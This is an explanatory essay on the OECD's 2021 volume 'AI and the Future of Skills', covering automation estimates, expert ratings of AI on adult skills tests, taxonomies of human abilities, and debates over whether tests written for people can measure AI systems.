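# The OECD's "AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1: Capabilities and Assessments" (2021)

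## What is this book, and why did the OECD commission it?

The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021) is a collection of papers on how to measure what artificial intelligence (AI) can do and compare it with what people can do. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a Paris-based body through which mostly wealthy countries compare and coordinate their policies. In education it is best known for PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, which tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. In 2019 the OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation began a project called Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills (AIFS), which the German labour ministry supported with a grant. The volume reports the project's first step.

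OECD staff wrote two of the book's 20 chapters. Nóra Révai, Mila Staneva and Abel Baret wrote the first, and Stuart Elliott, who led the project, wrote the last. Outside experts wrote the other 18 after an online meeting on 5-6 October 2020. The OECD had asked the psychologists among them to bring a list of human skills from their specialism, with sample test questions, and the computer scientists to explain how their field evaluates its systems. The book follows that plan in four parts, with an introduction, a part on human skills and tests, a part on AI and its measures, and a short part on what to do next. The chapters overlap and sometimes contradict one another, and Révai, Staneva and Baret deliberately left the contradictions in.

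In his foreword, Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, calls the project a first step towards a "PISA for AI". PISA relates schooling to skills, and the OECD's adult survey relates skills to work. A regular measurement of AI would relate both to the technology. The book is a technical report on method. As the first chapter explains, it does not cover AI's effects on work or how to study them. The project as a whole had the more ambitious aim of working out which human capabilities would be too difficult for AI over the next few decades, and what education would let most people acquire some of them.

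Révai, Staneva and Baret say in a note that they use "skills", "abilities", "capabilities" and "competences" interchangeably, but some later chapters depend on the differences between them. An ability is a general and fairly stable capacity, such as reasoning or spatial thinking, that lets someone learn skills. A skill is a learned proficiency at a kind of task, such as programming or reading a technical drawing. "Capability" is a convenient word for anything an AI system can do, whether or not people have an equivalent.

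### The trouble with counting automatable jobs

Economists had been estimating AI's effect on employment for years before the project began. In 2003, Autor, Levy and Murnane argued that computers could replace workers only in routine tasks, those that follow exact, repeatable procedures. Machines then began to translate and drive. In the best-known study of the following decade, Frey and Osborne asked what computers still could not do and named three bottlenecks: perceiving and handling things in messy surroundings, creative tasks, and social tasks such as negotiation.

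They first asked AI researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, using task descriptions from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Then they picked nine O*NET variables to represent the bottlenecks ("originality", for instance, represented creative work), estimated how those variables related to the 70 labels, and used the result to predict the chance of automation for all of the roughly 700 occupations in the database.

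Révai, Staneva and Baret mainly criticize the first stage. The researchers worked from one-line task descriptions, which give little idea of how difficult a task is. They had to judge a whole occupation at once, and nobody knows how they weighed its central tasks against its minor ones. It is also unclear whether they considered vision or common sense, which occupational databases tend to omit because all healthy people have them. Frey and Osborne kept only the occupations on which the researchers felt most confident, and did not report how much the researchers agreed.

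Later studies by economists and consultants repeated many of these faults. The McKinsey Global Institute, for example, linked 2,000 work activities to 18 capabilities without explaining how it matched them or how it decided what AI could do. Many studies also did not identify their experts or explain how readers could check the procedure. A further objection is that no expert knows enough about both AI and how employers design jobs to judge an entire job. This objection seems the hardest to meet, because a better questionnaire would not remove it.

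The published estimates give some reason to take the criticism seriously. The OECD's 2023 follow-up study, *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?*, compares three of them. Frey and Osborne found 47% of US employment at high risk of automation. Nedelkoska and Quintini found 14% of jobs prone to automation across 32 countries and economies, and Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn found 9% across 21. The OECD had supported both of the later studies, and both reused the labels that Frey and Osborne had collected for the 70 occupations. They changed the second stage by making estimates for individual jobs, because two people with the same job title may do quite different things. The studies also cover different countries, which must explain some of the gap. Still, the same set of expert opinions yielded both 47% and 9%, which suggests that the percentages reflect the statistical methods more than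 they reflect AI.

### The 2016 pilot

Elliott asked experts about test questions instead of jobs. He took the questions from the Survey of Adult Skills, which the OECD runs under its Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC). The survey tests people aged 16 to 65 in literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers, using everyday material such as job postings, web pages and household budgets.

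PIAAC suits the purpose because it places questions and people on the same 500-point scale. The OECD explains that a person at a given point has a 67% chance of correctly answering a question at that point. The scale is divided into levels, from below Level 1 to Level 5. Someone in the middle of Level 2 would therefore get about two-thirds of the Level 2 questions right, with a larger share of easier questions and a smaller share of harder ones. If experts can say which questions a computer could answer, the scale also shows which adults do about as well as the computer.

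Eleven computer scientists did the rating at a two-day workshop in 2016. The Russell Sage Foundation, an American funder of social science, hosted the workshop and paid part of the cost. The experts answered Yes, Maybe or No for each question. According to Elliott (2018), they agreed to consider techniques that researchers had already demonstrated, even if no one had built a product with them. They could also assume that several people would spend about a year adapting those techniques to the test, at a cost of no more than $1 million.

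Two literacy questions illustrate what the experts thought computers could and could not do. One gives the reader a web page about international telephone calls and asks when to use a particular calling code. Although this is a Level 3 question, a program could get close to the answer by searching the page for the code. The other, at Level 4, lists short descriptions of books on genetically modified food and asks which book criticizes the arguments on both sides. No word in the question identifies the right entry, so a program would have to understand the descriptions, which the experts thought was beyond the techniques of 2016.

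Overall, the experts placed AI at about Level 2 in all three skills. More than half of adults in OECD countries score at Level 2 or below. Elliott also estimated an upper bound for AI in literacy, first by counting a question as solvable if at least three experts thought AI could answer it, and then by asking three of the experts what computers would be able to do in ten years. Both methods gave an upper bound near Level 3.

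In *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand*, Elliott (2017) combined the ratings with survey data on how often people use these skills at work. He reported that 62% of workers in OECD countries used them daily at a proficiency that computers were "close to reproducing". Another 25% did not use them daily, and the remaining 13% used them daily at a higher proficiency than computers. The qualifier "close to" is important because the comparison uses what Révai, Staneva and Baret call the "projected" level of computer capabilities. This seems to mean the upper bound, not the Level 2 that the experts gave to existing techniques.

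The ratings were also less certain than a single level suggests. In its 2023 study, the OECD counted the 2016 votes again, treating a question as solvable by AI if most of the experts with a definite opinion said Yes. By that rule, AI could answer 55% of the literacy questions, including 71% of those at Level 2, 48% at Level 3 and 20% at Level 4 and above. These figures differ somewhat from Elliott's original ones. The average majority was 75%, but on about 40% of the literacy questions and around half of the numeracy questions, three or more experts answered "maybe" or "don't know".

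Individual experts were much further apart. Excluding "Maybe" answers, Ernest Davis of New York University gave AI 19% on numeracy, while Jerry Hobbs of the University of Southern California gave it 98%. Elliott checked the literacy result by dropping the more extreme experts and the questions on which people were unsure, and the result held. Level 2 is therefore a fair summary of expert opinion on literacy, but for numeracy it looks more like a midpoint between widely differing views.

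The ten-year forecasts had a similar problem. Davis, Kenneth Forbus and Art Graesser predicted that by 2026 AI would answer 80% of the hardest literacy questions but only 40% of the hardest numeracy questions. The numeracy figure is lower than the full group's rating of what AI could already do in 2016, because these three were the group's sceptics on numeracy. The choice of experts affected the result more than a decade of expected progress did.

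This is hard to reconcile with Schleicher's foreword to the volume, which states that AI was already outperforming most people on basic information-processing tasks in 2017. (The workshop took place in 2016, and Elliott's report came out in 2017.) No AI system took the test. The OECD had only the opinions of 11 people about systems that mostly did not exist. Elliott was more careful, pointing out that the pilot covered three of the many skills that jobs require, and that industry often takes a decade or more to adopt a new technique and sometimes never does.

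### What the new measures had to achieve

Révai, Staneva and Baret judged the pilot promising enough to extend, and they set three standards for the measures that would follow.

- **Valid:** a measure has to capture the AI capability that it claims to capture. Psychologists call the unobserved quality behind a test, such as numeracy, its construct.
- **Reliable:** results have to be consistent over time, which calls for recognised experts, a procedure that others can repeat, consistent test items and an open treatment of disagreement.
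- **Meaningful:** officials with no training in AI should be able to see what a result implies. For that the measures must cover the full range of relevant capabilities and allow a direct comparison with people.

The third standard is in tension with the first. A minister can immediately understand "as good as an adult at Level 2", but only because the scale comes from a test designed for people, and such a test may measure something different in a machine. This problem had already come up in the pilot, and several contributors to the volume argue it much more forcefully. The danger of overfitting had also come up in the pilot. An overfitted system does well on problems like those it trained on but fails on others that require the same capability.

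Computer scientists compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. Unlike the pilot, benchmarks test real systems. But researchers build them mostly for the problems they are currently working on, so many of the skills people use at work have no benchmark. The project therefore planned to draw on both benchmarks and expert judgement.

The plan covered six years from 2019. After the October 2020 meeting, the OECD planned to test different kinds of assessment task in 2021 and carry out a first systematic assessment of the full range of capabilities in 2022 and 2023. In 2024 it would analyse what the results implied for work and education. The project would then end with a proposal for regular updates. The OECD eventually published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025, still in beta.

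### AI as the authors saw it in 2020

Forbus, a computer scientist at Northwestern University and one of the pilot's 11 raters, wrote the chapter on the technology itself. He uses "revolution" only for advances that people widely use and benefit from, which excludes laboratory demonstrations, and he counts three in progress. The first is deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data. The second is knowledge graphs, which store facts and the relations between them in a form that machines can use; Google's held 70 billion facts. The third is reasoning, in which programs combine facts to reach new conclusions.

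He compares people and AI on four dimensions of reasoning. The first, depth, is the number of steps a task requires. For example, answering "How old is the president of Germany?" takes two. The second is how many types of knowledge a reasoner can use, and the third is how broad that knowledge is. The fourth, flexibility, is the ability to use all of this quickly in a new situation, even with little information.

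| Dimension | People | AI systems in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of reasoning | Medium | Very high |
| Types of knowledge | Many | Few |
| Breadth of knowledge | Wide | Narrow |
| Flexibility of reasoning | High | Low |

The "very high" refers to specialised programs. For example, Amazon's engineers found faults in a design with a model checker, which searches through the possible sequences of events. Some of the faults appeared only after more than 30 events. Forbus thought deep learning was much weaker at reasoning. Changing a few pixels could make a network misread a picture, and a person would need to live about 6,800 years to see as many games of Go as the program AlphaGo had. The language model GPT-3 could write passages that seemed plausible locally but were often incoherent as a whole and often wrong.

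The right-hand column of the table is now out of date. When the OECD repeated the literacy exercise in 2021, experts rated AI as able to answer 80% of the questions, up from 55% the first time, and most of them expected it to answer every question by 2026. In late 2026, a single general-purpose model works across mathematics, programming and ordinary text, so "few", "narrow" and "low" no longer describe the best systems.

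Forbus's advice on measurement has lasted better than his table. He notes that psychologists long ago gave up on finding a single test for human intelligence, and he argues that no single test will work for AI either. He recommends a battery of tests covering learning, knowledge, reasoning and agency, meaning a system's ability to manage its own work and learning over long periods. He says AI researchers should design it with psychometricians, the specialists in mental testing, because they have more experience measuring complex human abilities reliably.

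## Which human abilities and job skills should AI be compared on?

Building a battery of tests like the one Forbus recommends requires choosing what to test. Patrick Kyllonen of the Educational Testing Service in the United States proposes starting from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, a hierarchy of human cognitive abilities that psychologists derived from correlations among test scores. Other contributors would start from AI research, from what animals and small children can do, or from jobs.

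### How test scores become a list of abilities

In 1904 Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He explained this with a single general factor that affects every test. Kyllonen reports the same pattern in PISA, where mathematics, verbal, science and problem-solving scores correlate at 0.8 to 0.9 (1 is a perfect correlation). In the 1930s Louis Thurstone gave a broader set of tests to college students and found evidence of narrower factors too, including verbal comprehension and spatial visualisation.

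The two findings are compatible if several factors affect a score at once. In a simple version:

score = *a* × general factor + *b* × broad ability + a part specific to the test

Suppose *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.4 for every test, and the factors are uncorrelated and on the same standard scale. Two tests of the same broad ability then correlate at 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65. Two tests of different broad abilities share only the general factor, so they correlate at 0.7² = 0.49. Factor analysis starts with the correlations and finds factors and weights that could have produced them. With these invented weights, the general factor accounts for 49% of the variance in scores. Kyllonen gives a range of 30% to 70% for real tests.

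John Carroll reanalysed 460 datasets in this way and published the result in 1993. He put the general factor at the top, eight broad abilities below it and many narrow abilities at the bottom. He also had to judge which factors from different studies were the same. The CHC model, from 2001, merges Carroll's scheme with an older one by Raymond Cattell and John Horn. Its current form has 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch, though most accounts focus on about ten.

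Factor analysis relies on differences between people's scores, so it cannot detect an ability that all adults have equally.

### Kyllonen's selection

Kyllonen thinks the broad abilities are the right level for assessing AI, but he would not use all of them.

| Broad ability | Sample task | Use for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Work out the rule that separates two groups of figures, then sort eight more | Yes |
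| Crystallised intelligence | Choose the closest synonym for a word | Yes |
| Visual perception (spatial ability) | Imagine painting a block red and cutting it into 27 equal cubes. How many have exactly one red side? (Six) | Yes |
| Retrieval (fluency and creativity) | List what would happen if people did not have to eat | Yes |
| Memory | Repeat a string of digits | No |
| Auditory perception | Say whether two sound patterns are the same | No |
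| Processing speed | Circle the two identical numbers in each row, against the clock | No |
| Emotional intelligence | Say how a man who is normally good with gadgets feels when he cannot get his new phone to work | Added |
| Collaboration and communication | Reach a group decision when each member knows different facts | Added |

He gives several reasons for dropping memory. Psychologists' memory tests use arbitrary material, and the factor has no distinctive relation to success in education. Working memory (holding information in mind while using it) overlaps heavily with fluid intelligence. Technology has also reduced the need to memorise strings of words and symbols. He considers auditory perception important for people but too close to the senses to matter much here. Tests of processing speed are mostly easy, timed versions of other tests, so he expects them to reveal little about a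 machine. He also treats movement, touch and smell as less central.

Carroll's survey leaves out emotional intelligence, which became a research topic only in 1993. Later studies found that it behaves like another broad ability, distinct from the rest. Kyllonen would measure it only with tests that have scored answers, not with questionnaires in which people rate themselves. He adds collaboration because it will probably be valuable in the future economy, but he is unsure whether anyone could build a test of how well a machine collaborates.

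He also records five criticisms of CHC:

- It contains too many abilities, with too little evidence for some of them.
- Its users play down the general factor, although that factor often explains more of the variation in scores than the broad abilities do.
- Its treatment of mental speed is out of date.
- It ranks quantitative ability too low, given that mathematical prodigies exist. (This seems to apply more to Carroll's model, because Kyllonen's own annex lists quantitative knowledge among CHC's broad abilities.)
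- It combines recalling facts with producing ideas, although only the second is creative.

A rival model with verbal, perceptual and image-rotation factors fits some datasets better than CHC. But one of its designers, Wendy Johnson, doubts that either model has found the true divisions of the mind, because factor analysis "spits back at us only what we put into it". Kyllonen still considers CHC good enough to build on. That seems reasonable for choosing human tests, since the models largely agree on the main broad abilities, but it is harder to tell whether those divisions apply to machines.

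### A list for people and machines

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València, thinks lists of human abilities do not apply directly to AI. A list based on human populations can treat two different processes as one ability because people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. It can also separate similar processes because they depend on different genes or parts of the brain in humans.

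Kyllonen and Hernández-Orallo classify reasoning differently. Kyllonen puts both induction (finding a rule from examples) and deduction (drawing conclusions that must follow from given statements) under fluid intelligence. Hernández-Orallo separates them because they may rely on different mechanisms. The model checkers that Forbus described support this separation, since they follow long chains of consequences but do not learn from examples.

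His alternative is a list of 14 abilities that he and Karina Vold published in 2019. They combined the CHC broad abilities with the main topics of animal-cognition research, the subject areas of a leading AI journal, and two lists that AI researchers had drawn up for general AI. They merged synonyms and treated two abilities as separate if a system, natural or artificial, could conceivably master one while failing at the other.

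Six of Hernández-Orallo's 14 abilities concern thinking and learning: memory, attention and search, learning and abstraction, quantitative and logical reasoning, planning, and metacognition (judging one's own abilities and limits). Four concern perception and action: visual processing, auditory processing, sensorimotor interaction and navigation. The other four are comprehension and expression, communication, emotion and self-control, and modelling other minds. He leaves out processing speed because he does not regard it as an ability. He includes memory and hearing, which Kyllonen dropped.

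The rule can't be applied strictly, because one can conceive of a system that reads French but not German, and nobody wants a separate ability for each language. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that he had to balance distinctness and completeness against keeping the number of abilities manageable, so he settled on 14 partly for convenience. CHC is based on far more data, but all of it is about people.

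### Skills that adult tests leave out

Lucy Cheke, Marta Halina and Matthew Crosby, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, look at what they call common sense skills, which are so basic that nobody tests adults for them. They take their list of skills from research on animals and child development. One is object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight, which children show at around 12 months. A cat that sees a mouse run into a tunnel can wait at the entrance, run to the other end or reach in with a paw because it understands that the mouse is still there.

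Nine of the skills concern space and objects. They include remembering where things are, seeing what an object can be used for and predicting that a ball will roll down a slope. Another 11 are social, and the differences between them can be small. Suppose an adult carrying a stack of books switches on a light with an elbow. A child who imitates the adult also uses an elbow, while one who emulates the adult understands the goal and uses a hand. According to the report, emulation is arguably the most effective way to learn a task and is hard for AI.

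Ordinary jobs depend on these skills. An office worker should process papers someone has put on the desk, but not papers that have fallen there from a shelf. To tell the difference, the worker has to recognise what another person intended. A robot carer would need object permanence to look for a hearing aid that has dropped out of sight.

*AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* stated in 2021 that AI had yet to achieve object permanence. That applied to the systems of the time, but the general concern is still current. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) write in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that even systems that otherwise seem highly capable are still unreliable at perceiving and acting in visually complex natural settings.

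Three further chapters cover skills that schools and employers value. Filip De Fruyt sorts social-emotional skills into five groups (collaboration, engaging with others, emotion regulation, task performance and open-mindedness), which match the five main dimensions of personality. Researchers usually measure these skills by asking people to describe themselves, and it is unclear what a machine's self-description would mean. Anita Woolley studies collective intelligence, a group's ability to do well across many kinds of task. In her early work with colleagues, a single factor predicted over 40% of the variation in group performance. A later analysis of more than 1,300 teams found that how members worked together was over twice as important as their individual skills. She suggests judging an AI system by how much it improves a group's collective intelligence, which is one answer to Kyllonen's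 doubt about testing collaboration. Samuel Greiff and Jan Dörendahl add school subjects such as reading, mathematics and science, and skills that apply across subjects, such as problem solving and creativity.

### Abilities or jobs?

Three other chapters base the comparison on work. Phillip Ackerman focuses on occupational knowledge, which he divides into knowing that something is true, knowing how to do something, and tacit knowledge. One of his sample items is from a trade test for carpenters. Britta Rüschoff suggests using the examinations from German vocational training. Her sample materials, for advanced manufacturing technicians, include a technical drawing, a work assignment, multiple-choice questions and a short open question. David Dorsey and Scott Oppler would choose occupations from an existing taxonomy and assess AI against what those occupations require.

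A ministry that wants to know whether AI can do a technician's work would learn much more from a technicians' examination than from a synonym test. Forbus, who also wanted measures based on tasks, thought the German examinations might be adaptable for AI.

Hernández-Orallo objects that success at one task is weak evidence of what else a system can do. Computers surpassed people at chess in the late 1990s, but AI took about 20 more years to match people at Go, using a completely different approach. Robots had long been cleaning floors, yet in 2021 none could properly clean a table full of objects. Tasks also change, partly because of AI, so a list of today's tasks soon goes out of date. He accepts exceptions for standardised tasks such as driving. But he expected AI to become less specialised in order to be profitable, because a system with general abilities can learn new tasks as they appear.

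That expectation has proved right, which weakens his chess example. A chess program's success is no evidence that it can do office work, but a general-purpose model's success at one office task is at least some evidence that it can do similar ones. But his objection still applies to vocational examinations. An examiner can test an apprentice on a few tasks because the examiner can safely assume that the apprentice also understands instructions and knows that a dropped screw still exists, whereas each of those assumptions has to be checked for a machine.

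One weakness of testing abilities is that someone must then work out which abilities a job needs. Kyllonen points out that O\*NET already does this for people. Eight analysts rate each of more than 950 occupations on 52 abilities, and the cognitive ones largely agree with CHC. But O\*NET assumes a human worker. Prunty and colleagues argue that its skills list emphasises what distinguishes one adult from another and neglects what all adults share. For example, an analyst has little reason to record that an electrician needs object permanence. Prunty and colleagues also object that Edwin Fleishman's older work, which underlies O\*NET's abilities list, gives a prominent place to physical abilities that do not apply to AI.

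### What later researchers did with the lists

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) used CHC much as Kyllonen had suggested, but their purpose was to measure artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapted human tests for ten abilities drawn from CHC and gave each ability a weight of 10%. Kevin McGrew, who helped create the CHC model, co-wrote the paper.

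OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 earned all 10 points each for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 for visual processing and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn new information and keep it.

The largest gap was therefore in an area that Kyllonen had suggested leaving out. He mostly had in mind artificial tests in which people memorise digits or word lists, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues also ask whether a system remembers a user's corrections and applies them later without a reminder. But his argument depended partly on how memory relates to other abilities and to education in humans. That human pattern was a poor guide to GPT-5, which scored 7 out of 10 on reasoning and zero on memory storage.

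The unevenness also makes the total hard to interpret. People who score well on one ability tend to score well on others, so an average is a fair summary. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequate performance across all the abilities, and it compares models using different ways of combining the scores. An ordinary average gives GPT-5 57%, but a geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together) gives it zero because one of the scores is zero. Neither figure helps much in choosing a system for a particular job.

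*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the CHC approach with drawing on a century of test construction and having a clear comparison group. It also finds the definition ambiguous about whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, gives a different list, based on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as mental testing. The authors work or have worked at Google DeepMind. They name eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. They add two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. The list is closer to Hernández-Orallo's than to Kyllonen's because it includes attention and metacognition as separate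 faculties.

Burnell and colleagues don't count speed as a faculty either, because it depends partly on hardware and networks. But they would measure it on every task, since a driving system that recognises a hazard too late is useless. This seems better than Kyllonen's solution, because speed affects a system's value even if it reveals little about how the system thinks.

They would give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A profile would then show what percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty. This is still a plan, and the published profiles are of hypothetical systems. The authors say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

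The study by Prunty and colleagues comes closest to settling the dispute over whether to compare AI on abilities or on jobs. Hernández-Orallo and Cheke co-wrote it, and its 18 capabilities reflect the interests of both. The capabilities fall into four groups: memory, executive control, understanding of objects and space, and social and communicative capabilities.

The method assesses AI systems and jobs separately. For systems, a language model follows written rules to rate, from 0 to 5, how much of each capability a benchmark question demands. A system's results then show the level at which it starts to fail. Similarly, knowing that a high jumper can clear two metres is more useful than knowing that they cleared 85% of past jumps, because the percentage depends on where the bar was. For jobs, 410 employees in six occupational fields were asked how important each capability was to their work.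 Combining the system and job results gives an estimate of how well a system suits a task.

This division of labour avoids an objection to the earlier automation studies, that no expert knows enough about both AI and jobs to judge an entire job. Employees describe only their own work, and tests measure what the AI can do. When a new model appears, researchers can rerun the tests without asking the employees again.

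The estimates are still rough. Employees rated how much a capability matters, not how much of it the job requires, so a high score does not mean that a system is good enough. The authors recommend using the method to choose what to try out first. They also found that work activities in different fields drew on much the same core capabilities. If that holds, a list of basic abilities may show whether AI is ready for work in general but do little to distinguish an electrician's job from an accountant's, which would still require something like Rüschoff's examinations.

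## Can tests written for people measure AI?

Rüschoff's examinations already exist, and so do tests for most of the abilities on Kyllonen's list. Giving them to AI would be the cheapest way to compare it with people, but several contributors to the OECD volume doubted that the results would mean much.

Révai, Staneva and Baret argue for trying to measure AI with tests written for people. A test question is precise, so a computer scientist can work out what it takes to get from the information supplied to the answer. Large surveys have also recorded how adults of different ages and occupations do on the same questions, so a machine's results can be compared with theirs immediately. Psychologists have refined such tests for a century, and even Ernest Davis, one of the volume's strongest critics of the idea, calls the science behind them "powerful and deep".

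The 2016 pilot had already produced a counter-example, a question that requires counting the objects in a picture. Almost every adult can see the objects, so a wrong answer suggests trouble with numbers. A 2016 computer program could count without error but might fail to pick out the objects. The question therefore tests numeracy in adults but vision in the program, and better vision would raise the program's "numeracy" score even if its ability to work with numbers stayed the same.

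### Hernández-Orallo's six reasons

What the bottle question lacks is measurement invariance. A test has this property if people with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

Once the tester knows someone's ability, knowing their group adds nothing. The bottle question breaks the rule because a program with an adult's grasp of numbers would still score lower than the adult. Hernández-Orallo's first reason for not giving human tests to AI is that they lack invariance beyond the human population, and sometimes even beyond adults. He has five more:

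- People have bodies and act in the world, whereas many AI systems are only components of something larger.
- One person can do well on many tests. "AI can do A and B" typically means that one system does A and another does B.
- Developers can build a system for a particular test, using specialised knowledge and carefully chosen training data.
- AI has abilities that people lack, and human tests do not look for them.
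- A score leaves out the data, the computing power and the human labour (labelling pictures, for example) behind it.

His evidence comes from intelligence tests. Researchers had built programs for number series, odd-one-out problems and grids of figures with one figure missing, even though such tests should be hard to beat by specialising, because they call for abstract reasoning and little knowledge. As new types of problem became available, programs took less and less time to master them, but used more and more computing power. A person who does well on such a test will probably do well at many other things, because of the general factor that Spearman found. The programs could do nothing else, so their scores predicted nothing beyond the test.

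School exams gave a similar result. In 2016 no system came close to passing a science exam for American fourth-graders, who are about nine years old. In 2019 a system called Aristo did well on school science exams, but Hernández-Orallo argues that minor changes to the questions could still make such systems fail.

He doesn't want to discard human testing altogether. He suggests that researchers who compare AI with people report the percentage of people a system outperforms, because a single "human-level" average is misleading. He also thinks people should take tests with the tools they normally use, as they already do with calculators. This would make the comparison harder for AI, since an adult with a chatbot is a much stronger competitor than the adults in the OECD's survey data.

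### Davis's four warnings

Davis's main concern is what a good test result shows. When people do well, an examiner can be fairly confident that they know the material. Davis calls the same conclusion about an AI system "altogether unreliable" and gives four reasons for caution.

**Different questions are hard for people and for AI.** Test designers order questions by how hard people find them, but searching the whole web for an answer may be easier for a program than finding it in the text supplied. Davis describes a program that might be able to say what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, a question from a New York State exam for eighth-graders. The same program might fail to answer "Is it possible to fold a watermelon?", which no examiner would bother to ask a teenager.

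**Trivial formatting changes can affect results.** GPT-3 failed a question it would otherwise have got right because experimenters had accidentally left a blank space at the end of a line.

**Testers take human abilities for granted.** Their tests leave out common sense and do not reward candidates for answering "I don't know", although recognising the limits of one's knowledge is often important at work.

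**Rare errors can be disastrous.** Davis and Gary Marcus gave GPT-3 a story about someone who stirred lemonade with a cigarette. The program continued it with the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. A test can easily miss errors like this if they are rare. The PIAAC numeracy test has 56 questions, and a system that makes a terrible mistake once in every 1,000 tasks has about a 95% chance of completing a test that long without making one. In an office that gave it 100 tasks a day, it would make one about every two weeks.

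Richard Granger, of Dartmouth College, explains why even a longer test might not solve this. Any departure from a photocopier's specification is a fault, but nobody can write a precise specification for a digital assistant such as Siri, so people recognise its errors only when they see them. A tester can't write questions about faults that nobody has imagined. Employers can't foresee every error either, but they don't need to with human applicants, who can be trusted to avoid errors such as putting a phone in the coffee machine.

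Granger's best example is handwriting recognition. By the late 1990s, researchers were reporting precise success rates, such as 91.4%. To keep out automated programs, websites then began asking visitors to read distorted letters. People could read them easily, but the recognition programs did very badly, and no method could reliably read many of the popular versions until 2014.

A low score can mislead as well. Davis points out that word processors largely displaced typists without being able to feed paper or change a ribbon. A typing test would have been useless for predicting this.

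### Faults that psychologists already know about

Kyllonen's chapter offers a possible reply, which is that testers of people have met many of these problems before. He explains three concepts from test theory:

- **Construct-irrelevant variance:** something other than the intended construct affects the score. A mathematics test, for example, may also depend on whether the candidate can understand a diagram. The bottle question is another case.
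- **Teaching to the test:** instruction in a test's incidental features raises the score but not the ability. This is what happened with the programs built for intelligence tests.
- **Construct underrepresentation:** the test covers only part of the construct, as a vocabulary test covers only part of verbal ability. A science exam with no watermelon questions has this fault if the aim is to measure a machine's understanding of the physical world.

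The concepts suggest remedies. Examiners make adjustments for candidates with poor sight, and they could similarly describe the bottles to a program in words. Kyllonen also notes that teaching to the test shows up when a candidate's result is out of line with their results on related tests, a check the specialised programs would have failed.

But the first remedy works only if testers know which parts of the test are irrelevant. The PIAAC numeracy test deliberately uses graphs, tables and images, because adults encounter numbers in those forms. If the OECD removed them, the machine would take an easier test than the adults did.

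Underrepresentation is a bigger problem. A short vocabulary test is useful because people who know many words usually read well too. Researchers cannot assume that about a machine, so they would have to test its reading separately, and the vocabulary test would save them no work. Kyllonen's concepts also do not cover the cost of producing a score or rare disasters. They help researchers find faults in a test, but researchers must still work out most of the fixes afresh for machines.

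### The OECD tries it

The OECD tried using tests written for people anyway, mostly by asking experts to rate the questions. *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) describes the trials. Except in the last row, "Disagreement" in the table is the standard deviation of the experts' average ratings, in percentage points.

| Trial | Experts | Result | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult literacy, 2021 | 11 | AI could answer 80% of questions | 14.5 to 17.3 |
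| Adult numeracy, 2021 | 11 | About two-thirds of questions | 35.1 |
| Adult numeracy, 2022 | 4 specialists | About two-thirds of questions | 24.0 |
| PISA science, 2022 | 12, then 33 others | 61% average confidence in AI | 14.5 to 17.3 |
| Vocational exams, 2022 | 12 | Majority view on 9 of 13 tasks | Experts' averages ran from 30% to 73% |

The first two rows come from the repeat of the 2016 pilot. Experts had two weeks to rate their confidence, from 0% to 100%, that AI could answer each question. They then discussed the results online for four hours. The OECD concluded that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy and between 57% and 88% in numeracy.

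The numeracy ratings were lower than in 2016, by 16 percentage points at Level 3 and by 35 points at Level 4 and above, although AI had not become worse at mathematics. Five of the experts said no to almost every question and four said yes to most of them, so a single vote often decided the result. The optimists were imagining a separate system for each type of question, while the pessimists imagined one system that could handle all of them. This difference, the subject of Hernández-Orallo's point about systems A and B, had a large effect on the ratings.

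The OECD then recruited four specialists in mathematical reasoning. It gave them a description of the test and nine sample questions, and asked each to imagine a single system for the whole test. It also replaced the pilot's $1 million limit with the budget of a major commercial project. The specialists agreed in discussion, but their ratings varied widely. The most pessimistic rated existing systems, while the most optimistic rated what developers could build within a year. For these reasons, "about two-thirds" is a weak finding.

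Greater confidence did not mean greater agreement either. The experts were most certain in the 2021 numeracy round, where they also disagreed most. Only 18% of its questions drew a substantial share of uncertain answers, compared with 39% to 54% in most of the trials that used education tests.

For the science trial, the OECD used 20 published PISA questions and tested whether a larger panel of experts would do better. It contacted 189 computer scientists; 63 were interested and 33 finished the survey. Payment mattered a good deal in recruiting them. Their ratings resembled those of the 12 regular experts, though the new group was less confident about the harder questions (45% against 56%). The OECD decided that extra experts were not worth the cost and returned to small groups.

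The OECD could also check the experts' ratings, because researchers had run GPT-3.5 on 16 of the same questions. GPT-3.5 answered 12 correctly. The experts had expected it to succeed on 11 of those 12, but also on two of the four it got wrong. The OECD took this as evidence that experts can judge current AI correctly, which seems generous. If any rating above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the experts were right on 13 of the 16 questions, and someone who always predicted success would have been right on 12.

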